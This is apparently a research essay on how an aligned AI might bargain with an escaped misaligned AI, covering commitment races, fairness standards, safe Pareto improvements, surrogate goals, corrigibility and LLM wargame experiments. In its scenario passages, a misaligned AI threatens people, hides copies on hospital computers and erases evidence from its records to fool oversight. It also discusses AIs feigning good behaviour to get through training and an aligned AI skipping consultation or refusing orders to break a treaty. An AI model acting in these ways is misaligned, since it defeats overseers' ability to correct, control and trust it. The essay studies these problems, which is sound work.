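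The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AIs, describes a similar case in its 2026 research plan. Two AIs can each order a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has ordered. During that delay, both could lock in 60%.

Each AI has a reason to make its commitment unconditional, because the other can exploit a commitment that lapses when the two clash. If the aligned AI lowers its demand from 50% to 30% whenever the misaligned AI demands 70%, the misaligned AI will demand 70%.

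### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that AIs could have an incentive to commit as early as possible. He considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. Such agents are "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are also "cowards", because they give in to credible threats unless they expect doing so to harm their reputation. When two such agents interact, the one that commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

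Which AI counts as committing first depends on what each knows about the other when it decides, and it need not be the one that commits earlier in time. An AI that works out its rival's commitment before choosing its own has in effect moved second, even if the rival hasn't acted yet, so studying a rival carefully can be a disadvantage.

Each AI has an incentive to commit before it has thought things through, even though both would benefit from learning more first. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs bind themselves early to punish bullies heavily, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as a reasonable demand. When they meet many years later, each considers the other a bully, and they go to war. He adds that people whose aligned AI got into such fights might wish they had built an AI that only wanted paperclips, presumably because its enemies would have no reason to attack what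 people value.

Kokotajlo argues that even capable AIs may fail to foresee this danger and choose better commitments, because the race pushes them to commit while they are less wise than they will later become. He also argues that threats and costly fights may not be as rare among AIs as they are among people today. An AI could bind itself permanently by changing its code, and some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than any human. An AI that doesn't expect to meet many other powerful agents also has less reason to protect its reputation. Kokotajlo does not claim that disaster is the default outcome, and he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

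*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 reply, argued that a superintelligence could resist its rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The policy also doesn't make demands compatible, since two AIs that refuse to simulate each other can still commit to demands that total more than 100%, such as 50% and 70%. The author still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

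A reader's comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives a rule of this kind. Suppose both AIs commit to getting 51%. Each destroys anything the other holds above 49%, plus half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, which is much better than war. The extra destruction is meant to discourage greed, because without it an AI could demand 70% and lose nothing if its rival resisted.

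The rule wastes three times the overlap between the demands, so an overlap of two points wastes six points. Demands of 50% and 70% overlap by 20 points and would waste 60% of the prize, leaving the aligned AI with 10% and its rival with 30%. That is as destructive as the war in the example, and the aligned AI would do better to fight. The rule therefore helps only when the demands overlap slightly.

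### Before and after the programs are known

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from June 2026, divides the standoff into two phases. The dividing point, T, is the first time both AIs know which single program the other has committed to. A program is the procedure that will determine an AI's demands and what it does if bargaining fails, and it can take the other AI's program into account.

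After T, each AI credibly reports its demands and what it would do if they reached no agreement, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. Bargaining ends when the AIs agree on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones. In DiGiovanni's example of a lock-in, one AI demands 50% and the other demands 70%.

In one of his examples, an AI's program demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually accept this. Otherwise, it accepts no less than 50% and fights if the two disagree. It exploits a rival that always gives in, and it can agree to an equal split with one that insists on 50%, but it fights one that never accepts less than 70%.

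Before T, each AI can do three kinds of things. It can make a partial commitment, such as never accepting less than 50%. It can prepare, by thinking longer or developing new abilities. It can also open or close a channel for learning what its rival has committed to, such as a server that both sides trust.

An AI might close its channel to protect itself from a rival that can commit sooner. Suppose the aligned AI plans to demand 50% but can't yet credibly commit to it. If the misaligned AI locks in 70% and the aligned AI finds out, its best reply is to accept 30%. But if the misaligned AI knows the channel is closed, it can't expect its demand to change the aligned AI's plan. Demanding 70% would then get it 0.20, while demanding 50% would get it 0.50. This is dangerous because the misaligned AI can close its own channel for the same reason, and both may then commit without knowing what the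 other has done.

DiGiovanni does not assume that the AIs will reach an equilibrium. In the Chicken example, demands of 50% and 70% are not an equilibrium, because each AI would back down if it knew what the other had demanded. The AIs make these demands because each chose well given a wrong guess about the other and could not change its commitment afterwards. People often learn what to expect from each other through repeated dealings, but two AIs in their first serious standoff would have little such experience.

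This deliberately simple model includes only two AIs, assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that there is no private information, and leaves out the choices of human developers. DiGiovanni expects private information and weaker commitments to matter in reality, but doubts they would change which remedies are most promising.

### Why fairness does not settle the choice

The two AIs could avoid a clash if they agreed on what division was fair, but agreement is difficult. In the earlier example, where people value a share at its square root and the misaligned AI is risk-neutral, both sides prefer peace if people get between 0.36 and 0.75 of the prize. At least four standards of fairness pick different points inside that range.

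| Standard | People's share |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.500 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 0.545 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 0.546 |
| Shares in proportion to the chance of winning | 0.700 |

The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement, with each gain measured in that side's own utility. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each side gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have achieved.

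Each AI can make an honest case for the standard that suits it. The misaligned AI can say that the two parties should each get half. The aligned AI can say that it would probably win a war, or that it represents billions of people. People might also object that the Nash solution penalises their caution, since it would give them 0.675 if they were risk-neutral. The misaligned AI could answer that cautious people also benefit more from peace.

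In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) also acknowledges that there is no natural way to split utility evenly. Doubling every number in one side's utility function leaves its choices unchanged but changes which division gives both sides equal utility.

If the AIs negotiated over which standard to use, they would still be bargaining over the prize, because each can calculate what it would get from every standard. Even a tiny disagreement could be disastrous if both have bound themselves to punish unfairness. In the table, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ by less than a thousandth of the prize. Kokotajlo uses the same two standards in his example of AIs that end up at war.

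### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Yudkowsky proposes a rule for bargaining with a party that has a different idea of fairness. An AI should accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other party gets less than it would under the deal the AI considers fair. Suppose the AI thinks both sides should get 12, while its rival thinks the AI should get 11 and the rival 13. Without a deal, both get 8. If the AI accepted the rival's split, it would reward the rival for claiming a favourable standard. A deal that gives the AI 10 and the rival 11 avoids this, because the rival gets less than the 12 the AI considers fair, and both sides still do better than they would without a deal.

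*Cooperative Oracles* turns this rule into a formal model by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each side the share the other side considers fair for it. If the aligned AI thinks 50–50 is fair and its rival thinks the rival should get 70%, the aligned AI gets 30%, the rival gets 50%, and the remaining 20% is wasted. Neither can increase its own share by adopting a more selfish standard, since its standard only determines what the other gets. Another commenter objected that a selfish standard doesn't reduce its owner's share either, so a slightly spiteful AI would adopt one.

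Yudkowsky later described a randomized version. Suppose an AI thinks a 50–50 split is fair, and its rival offers it 40% and keeps 60%. The AI accepts with a probability just under 5/6. If a refusal leaves both with nothing, the rival expects slightly less than 50% (5/6 × 60%), so it gains nothing by asking for more than half. The AI still gets its 40% most of the time, whereas an AI that always refused unfair offers would get nothing.

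If a refusal leads to war, the rival still expects to get something, so the AI has to refuse more often. Let F be the rival's fair share, D the share it demands and W what it expects from war. The AI must accept with a probability below (F − W)/(D − W). The table gives the results when war is worth 0.20 to each side, as in the Chicken example.

| Rival demands | Limit on the chance of acceptance | Chance of war at that limit | What the AI that received the offer expects |
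|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 75% | 25% | 0.35 |
| 70% | 60% | 40% | 0.26 |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 0.20 |

The rival expects to get 0.50 in every row, so it has no selfish reason to demand more than half. But if it sincerely believes it deserves 60% and insists on it, war breaks out in at least a quarter of cases. People might find that risk intolerable and want their AI to accept the demand every time. If the rival expected this, it would have a reason to demand 60% whether or not it thought that was fair.

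The rule also requires the aligned AI to know what war is worth to its rival. If the misaligned AI actually expects 0.30 from war and the aligned AI accepts a 60% demand 75% of the time, making that demand is worth 0.525 to the misaligned AI, more than the 0.50 it could get by asking for half. Private information can therefore make probabilistic refusal fail as a deterrent.

### Making a clash less harmful

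The AIs could agree in advance to make clashes less destructive, rather than try to prevent every one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops a general theory of such agreements. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves none worse off, whatever would otherwise have happened.

In their main example, two countries both want a desert containing oil. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether its army should claim the desert or only defend the country's existing territory. The table shows the payoffs.

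| | Country B claims the desert | Country B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Country A claims the desert | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Country A holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country could instead raise no army and send only its leader to claim the desert. If both did so, there would be no war, and each would get 1. Normally this is a bad choice, because a country without an army is helpless against one with an army.

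The countries can solve this by instructing their commissions to choose only unarmed options, but to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were worth −3 to each country. The commissions' choice then has the same structure as before, so they should make the same decisions. Whenever the commissions would have started a war, the leaders now have a harmless clash that is really worth 1 to each country, and every other result stays the same.

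If each commission would claim the desert a quarter of the time, independently of the other, the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know how often their commissions would claim it, because neither country is worse off in every case. They also don't need to agree on who deserves the desert.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the rival does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones, or one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

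For the two AIs, a simulated war could take the place of the harmless dispute. In the Chicken example, a simulation with even odds would make a clash worth 0.50 to each AI instead of 0.20. But the AIs would have to keep bargaining as if a clash were worth only 0.20. Otherwise, the aligned AI would always demand 50%, and the misaligned AI would risk nothing by demanding 70%, so they could clash every time.

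The replacement can still be harmful. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI demands half of the influence over a successor's values. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Each adds a clause to its program under which both will try to seize power without using doomsday devices if their demands clash and both programs have the clause. They still fight, but less destructively, and neither changes its demand. Clifton suggests a related arrangement in which AIs whose commitments clash bargain again, for several rounds if necessary.

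An AI might refuse such a clause because it fears the protection will encourage its rival to demand more. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) examine when AIs would choose these arrangements for themselves. Under certain assumptions about what the AIs believe, each prefers an arrangement that leaves it no worse off than if it had accepted the other's demand in full. In the Chicken example, a clash would then leave the aligned AI with at least 0.30 and its rival with at least 0.50, the shares Armstrong's rule would give them.

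With that protection, however, the misaligned AI loses nothing by demanding 70%. It gets 0.70 instead of 0.60 if the aligned AI gives way, and still gets 0.50 if they clash. The aligned AI should therefore want proof that the protection hasn't raised the misaligned AI's demand.

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two tests of an AI's demand. An AI passes the first if it would have made the same demand had its rival refused the arrangement. It passes the second if it would have made the same demand had it known beforehand that its rival would refuse. An AI that demands 60% whether or not its rival accepts the arrangement, but would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of protection, passes only the first. Researchers don't yet know which test is necessary. The AIs might also insist on different arrangements, which would recreate the original problem of incompatible demands.

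Some safe Pareto improvements don't require AIs to read each other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what happens, including disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. Such promises could suit an AI whose rival can't inspect its code, though discovering a violation afterwards helps little if the violator has already won the war.

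### Deflecting threats with a surrogate goal

Here, a threat is a promise to do something harmful that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in doing. Suppose the misaligned AI threatens to kill many people unless it gets an extra 0.06 of the prize. The deaths would be as bad for the aligned AI's principals as losing 0.20 of the prize, and the misaligned AI would lose 0.02 by carrying out the threat. If the aligned AI gives in three times out of four, its principals lose an average of 0.045 through concessions and 0.05 through threats that the misaligned AI carries out.

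In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposes giving an AI a surrogate goal, one that doesn't matter to the people it represents. His example is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If the aligned AI cares as much about this as about the deaths, the misaligned AI can threaten to make a sphere instead of killing people. When the aligned AI refuses to concede, the misaligned AI makes the sphere and no one dies. People still lose 0.045 on average through concessions, but they no longer lose 0.05 through deaths.

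The misaligned AI does as well as before if the sphere also costs it 0.02 and the aligned AI gives in just as often. A surrogate goal is therefore a safe Pareto improvement rather than a way to resist threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, contrast a surrogate goal with a commitment never to give in, which makes the threatener worse off. They also point out that the AI's developers don't have to work out how likely a threat is or who has the stronger bargaining position.

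If the aligned AI treats threats against people and threats against its surrogate goal equally, its rival has no reason to choose the harmless threat against the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the AI care slightly more about the surrogate goal, so the rival gains slightly by switching. Oesterheld and colleagues mention another option, making the AI less likely to give in to threats against people, but this could backfire if the rival ignores the surrogate goal.

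The misaligned AI must also believe that the surrogate goal is real. Baumann thinks it might check by running a faithful simulation of the aligned AI. Creating the sphere has to be about as easy as causing the harm it replaces, and that could change if platinum became scarce or mining improved. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that one or both sides may not know exactly how attractive each threat is. The aligned AI might also want to delete the surrogate goal later because having it invites threats, so it would have to bind itself to keep the goal.

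Surrogate goals work only against harm meant to pressure the other side. If the misaligned AI attacks a data centre because it wants the hardware, or kills people because they might shut it down, making a platinum sphere instead would not serve its purpose. Much of the damage in a war between these two AIs could come from attacks like these.

### Unequal threats

The misaligned AI has many ways to threaten people because they care about their own lives, their families and the suffering of others. The aligned AI may have much less to threaten in return. It could threaten to destroy its rival's hardware, but the rival already expects this in a war, so the threat may not deter it. Destroying the resources that both sides want would also hurt people. Threatening retaliation is most useful if the misaligned AI has a lot to lose and the aligned AI can take it away without much harm to human interests.

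This imbalance affects even settlements that look fair. With the usual odds and war costs, and two risk-neutral sides, the Nash bargaining solution gives people 0.675 of the prize. If the misaligned AI could raise people's losses from war from 0.10 to 0.30 without increasing its own, people's share would fall to 0.575, even though they would still have a 70% chance of winning. The aligned AI could insist on calculating a fair share as if neither side could make threats, but then the two sides would have to agree on which acts are threats and which are ordinary parts of fighting a war.

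### When refusal deters threats

In the platinum sphere example, threatening people is worthwhile for the misaligned AI only if the aligned AI gives in more than a quarter of the time. A calculating rival therefore has no reason to make the threat if the aligned AI always refuses. This policy deters the rival only if the rival learns of it before committing itself to the threat, believes the aligned AI will keep to it, and would lose something by carrying out the threat.

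If the rival doesn't know about the policy, it may make the threat and carry it out. People then lose 0.20, compared with an average of 0.095 if their AI gives in three times out of four. If the rival never makes the threat when it recognises the policy in time, and always carries it out when it doesn't, refusing is better for people only if the chance of recognition is above 52.5%. Code that both sides can read would help the aligned AI show that it will refuse. But Macé and colleagues (2024) point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that transparency may also make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive.

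Refusal also won't stop a spiteful rival, or one that has already bound itself to carry out the threat. A rival that expects to deal with other AIs later might carry out a threat to build a reputation. Baumann warns that threateners might punish an AI for adopting a policy of refusal, to discourage others from doing the same, and that this punishment would target what the AI originally cared about. He therefore suggests adopting a surrogate goal before any policy that makes threateners worse off.

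An aligned AI could also mistake an ordinary demand for extortion. A misaligned AI that expects 0.25 from war and asks for slightly more may prefer fighting to accepting less, in which case refusing would cause a war that a settlement could have avoided. The case is less clear if it asks for 0.35 and will fight over the difference only because it has committed itself to doing so. Baumann considers it quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trades.

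Probabilistic refusal could reduce the damage from such mistakes. If the aligned AI gives in to the threat against people slightly less than a quarter of the time, a rival still expects to lose by making it. If the rival makes it anyway, people lose about 0.165 on average instead of 0.20. But this again requires a good estimate of how much the rival would lose by carrying out the threat. If it would lose only 0.01 instead of 0.02, the aligned AI must give in less than one time in seven to keep the rival from expecting a gain.

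## Negotiators who answer to people

Bargaining models usually treat each side as a single decision-maker. An aligned AI, however, bargains on behalf of people who can overrule it, retrain it or switch it off, while an escaped misaligned AI answers to nobody. The aligned AI's promises are therefore harder to believe and its decisions may be slower, but people may give it resources that its rival would have to steal.

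### Promises that people could overrule

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down even when this interferes with its plans. Corrigibility is useful because nobody can be certain that a powerful AI has the goals its developers intended, and people need a way to recover from mistakes. But a corrigible AI can't guarantee anything that its principals might later forbid. If it signs a treaty and they order it to break the treaty a year later, it obeys. The misaligned AI therefore has to trust both the corrigible AI and its principals, including future leaders it can't yet identify.

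Suppose a treaty gives the misaligned AI 0.30 of the prize, compared with the 0.25 it expects from war. People might cancel the treaty once the AI has disarmed, leaving it with nothing, so it should sign only if it thinks the chance of this is below one in six. A 1% chance of cancellation each year adds up to more than that within 19 years, and a division of space would have to last much longer.

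People could offer the misaligned AI a larger share to make up for the risk that they later cancel the deal. If the AI thought there was a 40% chance of cancellation, it would need about 0.42 of the prize. That offer would suit people too if they agreed with the estimate, because they would expect to take the share back 40% of the time. But the deal could fail if people trusted themselves more than the AI did. If they were certain that they would keep their word, they would offer at most 0.40, because they expect 0.60 from war.

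The aligned AI could promise to disobey any order to break the treaty. If it then refused an order, its principals would find it hard to tell whether the reason was the treaty or that its goals had gone wrong. A misaligned AI might ask for such a clause to weaken people's control over the aligned AI.

### Ways to bind the principals

In principle, people could make a binding treaty and still keep a corrigible AI, if some mechanism reliably held them to the treaty so that their orders to the AI could not undo it. The mechanism would have to withstand people who have a very powerful AI on their side.

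An ordinary law is a weak mechanism because the legislature that passed it can repeal it. Developers could train the AI to obey its principals except when they order it to break the law, but this would give whoever writes the laws great power over the AI. That could be especially dangerous under an authoritarian government.

Hardware could bind people more firmly, as the chips that run only Consensus-1 do in the AI Futures Project's scenarios. A joint enforcer must not let either side correct it alone, because that side could then order it to ignore that side's violations. This restriction may leave people unable to fix the enforcer if it has the wrong goal.

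One compromise is to allow only corrections that both sides approve. The sides could then repair a fault that threatened both, but the misaligned AI would veto the repair of a fault that favoured it. Alternatively, an independent court could correct the enforcer. The court could work slowly, since the enforcer would deal with emergencies. But the two sides would have to agree on the judges and protect them from bribery, threats and manipulation by either AI.

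Smaller commitments require less trust. People could make their AI impossible to interrupt for only the few seconds it needs to complete an exchange. They could also place resources in escrow, with a simple device that releases them under set conditions. For example, the device could give the misaligned AI access to a data centre once sensors confirm that it has destroyed a stock of viruses. People couldn't take the data centre back, but they would keep full control of their own AI. The device works only for conditions it can measure, so it couldn't judge whether a distant colony had broken a treaty 500 years later.

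The principals could also set limits in advance and let the AI agree to anything within them. This speeds up negotiations, but if the misaligned AI learns the smallest share that people will accept, it can demand everything else. A strict limit can also cause war. With the usual odds and costs, both sides prefer peace if people get between 0.60 and 0.75 of the prize. Principals who forbid their AI to accept less than 0.70 may get better terms, but if they set the limit at 0.80, no settlement is possible.

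### Who can approve a settlement

No company or single government has clear authority to give away most of space, and future generations can't take part in the decision. In the later scenario from the AI Futures Project, Elara-3 tells the White House everything it discussed with its rivals, and the White House decides that the deal is the only way forward. The misaligned AIs tell their host governments only about the public arms treaty. By then the United States has given close allies votes on some high-stakes decisions, but only the highest levels of the American government know about the plan to divide space. A few officials therefore give up three-quarters of space on behalf of everyone else, even though their negotiator is honest with them.

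Excluding people also makes the settlement less secure. A government that later discovers the terms may refuse to honour them, and the misaligned AI has reason to consider that risk when deciding whether to sign. A public vote would give the settlement more authority, but it would take time and could reveal how much people fear a war.

Principals may also struggle to understand what they are approving. Two AIs could exchange thousands of proposals in an hour, so the principals would probably see a summary written by their own AI. The AI could largely determine their decision without lying, by choosing what to include. The principals could ask another AI to check the summary, but a copy of the same model might make the same mistakes.

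### What an aligned AI cannot copy

These restrictions would matter less if the aligned AI could match whatever its rival did. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines an unaligned AI controlling 1% of the world's resources and people controlling the other 99%. People could form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group gained influence as effectively as the AI, people should end up with 99% of the influence over the future.

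The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-term future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy. That strategy must also bring them influence they can use flexibly, since they don't yet know what they will want in the long run. Building factories and dispersing backups, for example, would help either side.

Christiano lists several ways the assumption could fail. The most important is that people may be unable to build aligned AIs at all, but others would matter even if they succeeded. People are physically fragile, and they need to survive to decide what they want. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten them with an engineered plague or damage the ecosystems they depend on. People could also have the advantage, because AIs depend on complicated infrastructure that people might be able to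 live without.

A rival could also change what the principals want. If an aligned AI's goal is to do whatever a particular person wants, a rival who manipulates that person can redirect the AI without touching its code. People could protect themselves by cutting off most contact with the outside world, but many would find that intolerable.

Threats can give a small group influence far out of proportion to its resources. In Christiano's example, 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't use the same threat to win that half back, because it would lose far more if the world were destroyed. Agents that don't mind the world being destroyed can also use dangerous technologies that more cautious agents would avoid.

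The 99 groups may also fail to work together. AIs with simple, explicit goals could combine those goals in a formal compromise, while people would first have to agree on how to govern their shared resources. Corrigibility adds a further difficulty, because an aligned AI that has to explain its plans and get approval before acting can copy only the strategies its principals can understand.

Carlsmith raises a longer-term concern that could remain even after alignment is solved. Values such as beauty and the prevention of suffering may be less competitive than a "locust-like" drive for growth and power. Suppose two sides start with equal resources and the misaligned side doubles its share of them every year, while the aligned side grows by only 90% a year because it spends some of its output on other things. After ten years, the misaligned side will have 63% of the total. A binding division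 at the start would prevent the difference in growth from determining the final shares.

Law and concern for casualties also restrict how the aligned AI can fight. It may need a court's permission to search a data centre, and it won't shut down a hospital's computers to delete one copy of its rival. A misaligned AI that knows this could hide copies of itself on hospital computers.

An honest AI can't bluff, which is a handicap in some negotiations. Silence may not protect its secrets, since by the unravelling argument its rival can take a refusal to answer as a sign of weakness. To keep its strength private, the AI would have to refuse every question on the subject, including those it would like to answer. But if it could prove that it never lies, it could state its strength and be believed, which would remove one cause of war.

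### What trust can provide

Human support could outweigh these handicaps if it brings enough resources. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, over 300,000 automated researchers improve Elara-3 once its company has most of OpenBrain's computing power. The United States also offers 15% of its AI computing power to countries that let American inspectors search their large data centres for Agent-4. A misaligned AI would find it much harder to organise such a search openly.

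Honesty also helps developers keep an AI aligned. In the same scenario, Elara-3's predecessor tells the truth about its own behaviour, so its developers notice when its goals start to drift and can correct them. The author thinks this honesty tends to carry over to later versions, though other goals that emerge in training could override it.

But people may not know which AI to trust. When the American government in the scenario orders the two AIs to test each other, Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its own records, and it draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour. Human experts find the test results ambiguous. The countries that later run Agent-4 turn down the American offer of computing power.

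In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) also doubts that good AIs would reliably protect people from bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, and people may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act. He considers several extreme measures, including relying on friendly AIs that people can't correct. Such an AI could respond faster and make firmer promises, but people would have no remedy if it turned out to be less friendly than they thought.

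### Leaders who gain from war

An AI can also be perfectly loyal to principals who want a war that most people don't. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, study leaders whose share of the gains from war differs from their share of the losses. They define a leader's bias as the leader's share of the gains divided by the share of the country's wealth that the leader has at risk. A leader who has 1% of the wealth at risk but would receive 3% of the gains has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains and losses as the country as a whole does.

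If both leaders have a bias of 1, can make payments and can bind themselves to peace, they never go to war. Jackson and Morelli call this result "unbiased peace" and suggest that it may explain why democracies rarely fight each other, if democratic leaders tend to be less biased than dictators. But a democratic leader may gain from war, for example through a better chance of re-election. A leader who fears losing office after a defeat may have a bias below 1, and so be more reluctant to fight than the country as a whole.

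In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War destroys 10 of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. An unbiased leader expects to gain 20 and lose 30, so they avoid war. A leader with a bias of 3 counts the expected gain as 60 and attacks unless the other country pays them at least 10, the most an unbiased leader would pay to avoid war. The table shows the average gain or loss for each country as a whole.

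| | Country B's leader is unbiased | Country B's leader has a bias of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country A's leader is unbiased | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| Country A's leader has a bias of 3 | +10, −10 | −10, −10 |

Citizens can therefore benefit from a leader who is more eager for war than they are, as long as the other country's leader isn't. People might similarly get better terms from a misaligned AI by using an aligned AI that exaggerates the benefits of war. But this only works if they predict the situation correctly. If the winner in the example could take 60 instead of 40, the leader with a bias of 3 would demand about 16.7 to keep the peace. The other country would still give up no more than 10, so the two would fight.

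When treaties aren't binding, paying such a leader more can make war more likely. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a payment of 10 raises the aggressor's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, and the aggressor still attacks. A payment of 8 barely changes the odds and prevents war.

Private interests can also prevent a settlement between the two AIs. Suppose the aligned AI answers to a few leaders who would bear only a tenth of the 0.10 that war would cost their side. Victory would also bring them prestige worth 0.10. With a 70% chance of winning, they value war at 0.7 × 1.1 − 0.01 = 0.76, but the misaligned AI will concede at most 0.75. An AI that follows these leaders' wishes exactly will fight, even though the population would prefer any share above 0.60 to war.

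Leaders may also find it hard to retreat from public threats. If voters punish leaders who back down, threats become more believable, but leaders have more to lose by compromising. Suppose unbiased leaders publicly vow never to accept less than 80% of the prize. If breaking the vow would be as bad for them as losing 16% of the prize, they would rather fight than accept even 75%. Their AI might have found an acceptable deal in private talks, but the public would then have had less control over the terms.

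### When alignment is not sufficient

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni examine whether aligning AIs with human intentions would be enough to prevent wars that people don't endorse. They count a conflict as unendorsed if an AI's overseers, thinking carefully when they deployed the AI, would not have approved of the conflict. Approval at the moment of attack doesn't count, because by then the overseers could have been manipulated or badly advised.

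Two aligned AIs would fight such a war only if they lacked some ability needed for cooperation or misunderstood what their overseers want, and if consulting the overseers failed to correct the problem. The same failures could affect an aligned AI facing a misaligned one, but a war could then also start because of the misaligned AI alone.

The AI needs to understand, among other things, how bad its overseers would find a particular conflict and how they would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem, such as a choice between two standards of fairness. They may have no settled view on how to approach such a problem, so the AI could be wrong about them even if it had taken account of everything they told it.

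An aligned AI should normally check with people before doing anything irreversible. If it makes a serious mistake in 10% of crises and consultation misses 20% of those mistakes, uncaught mistakes lead to war in only 2% of crises. But the two failures may have a common cause. A crisis that moves too fast for the AI to think clearly probably also leaves people too little time to correct it.

An AI that cares only about its principals could also have good reason not to ask them. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that they would reject a proposed settlement, and that accepting it against their wishes would lower their payoff by 0.20. Asking first would then raise their expected payoff by 0.01. But if the delay creates a 10% chance of a surprise attack by the rival that would lower their payoff by 0.30, it reduces their expected payoff by 0.03.

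Consultation also comes too late if the AI has already made a commitment without recognising how much depended on it. Even when people are consulted in time, they may rely on AIs to explain a bargaining problem that no person fully understands, and a small error early in that explanation could lead them to approve a disastrous commitment. Clifton and colleagues want research on preventing both failures. They suggest a manual for overseers, which might include instructions to stop AIs from reasoning about certain subjects, such as distant superintelligences. Such reasoning could draw an AI into a contest over commitments before its overseers had decided how to handle one.

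People could leave this research to aligned AIs, which might do it far faster. Clifton and colleagues accept that this is a reason to put off questions that can wait and focus on how to use such assistants well. But an AI could make an irreversible commitment before anyone gives it the results. AI systems might also become misaligned, and impossible to correct, before they can contribute much to the research.

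### When alignment is not necessary

Even if developers fail to align an AI, they may be able to make it less inclined to fight. Clifton and colleagues think developers are unlikely to control in detail how a misaligned AI bargains, but might influence broad tendencies such as spite. This could help prevent outcomes worse than extinction, such as AIs carrying out terrible threats against each other.

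In one thought experiment, two AI security systems train together, each guarding a vault and reporting to people. Developers repeatedly keep whichever system gets the higher reward. Suppose one system can interfere with the other, losing 1 point itself but making its rival lose 3. If the two were tied, interfering would put it 2 points ahead, so this kind of selection favours interference. If developers instead compared each system with a fixed standard, interfering would only lower the system's own score by 1 point.

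Developers can see this danger without knowing what goals the systems will end up with. An AI could learn to want something other than human approval and still learn to damage whatever its rivals value. Clifton and colleagues compare this to human evolution. An observer might not have predicted exactly what people would come to value, but could have predicted that they would sometimes want to help or harm each other.

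Spite is most dangerous if it extends to every opponent. Training in several competitive environments might encourage this, because a general rule to work out what an opponent wants and damage it is simpler than a separate rule for each environment. An AI that trains alone could also pick up spiteful habits from other agents in its training material. Clifton and colleagues therefore think it is worth rewarding helpful behaviour and punishing antisocial behaviour early in training, even if developers can't be sure the effects will last.

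Developers have to take these measures before the AI starts "playing the training game", which means behaving well to get through training with its own goals intact. After that, rewards may only teach it to look peaceful. Developers can't retrain a system that has already escaped, so its willingness to settle may depend on choices they made before they knew it was misaligned.

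## Experiments with people and language models

Rationalist theory predicts fighting only when something specific blocks a deal. A good test therefore starts with a game that has at least one settlement both players prefer to fighting. The experimenter then adds one obstacle, such as hidden information, and measures how much more often the players fight. Experiments with people have come closer to this design than experiments with language models.

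### People bargaining for money

Political scientists have tested two of the causes of war, commitment problems and private information, by having people play laboratory games with the same payoff structure as formal models of war. Fighting became much more common when the players faced a commitment problem, but adding private information made no significant difference when power was about to shift. A case study of Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War supported these findings.

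The second result doesn't show that private information is harmless, because a coming shift in power can cause war without it. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, the declining side knows everything about its rival and still attacks. If such a shift already leads many pairs to fight, there are fewer peaceful pairs that private information could push into war.

Players lost only a few dollars when an opponent broke a promise, whereas a country might lose lives. The small stakes matter less than they seem to, because the theory's predictions depend on the relative size of the payoffs, not the absolute size. But people may take more risks when they can lose only a few dollars, and they bring habits of trust and anger that an AI might lack.

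### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. Rivera et al. (2024) had already found that several models tended to escalate in simpler wargames.

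On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
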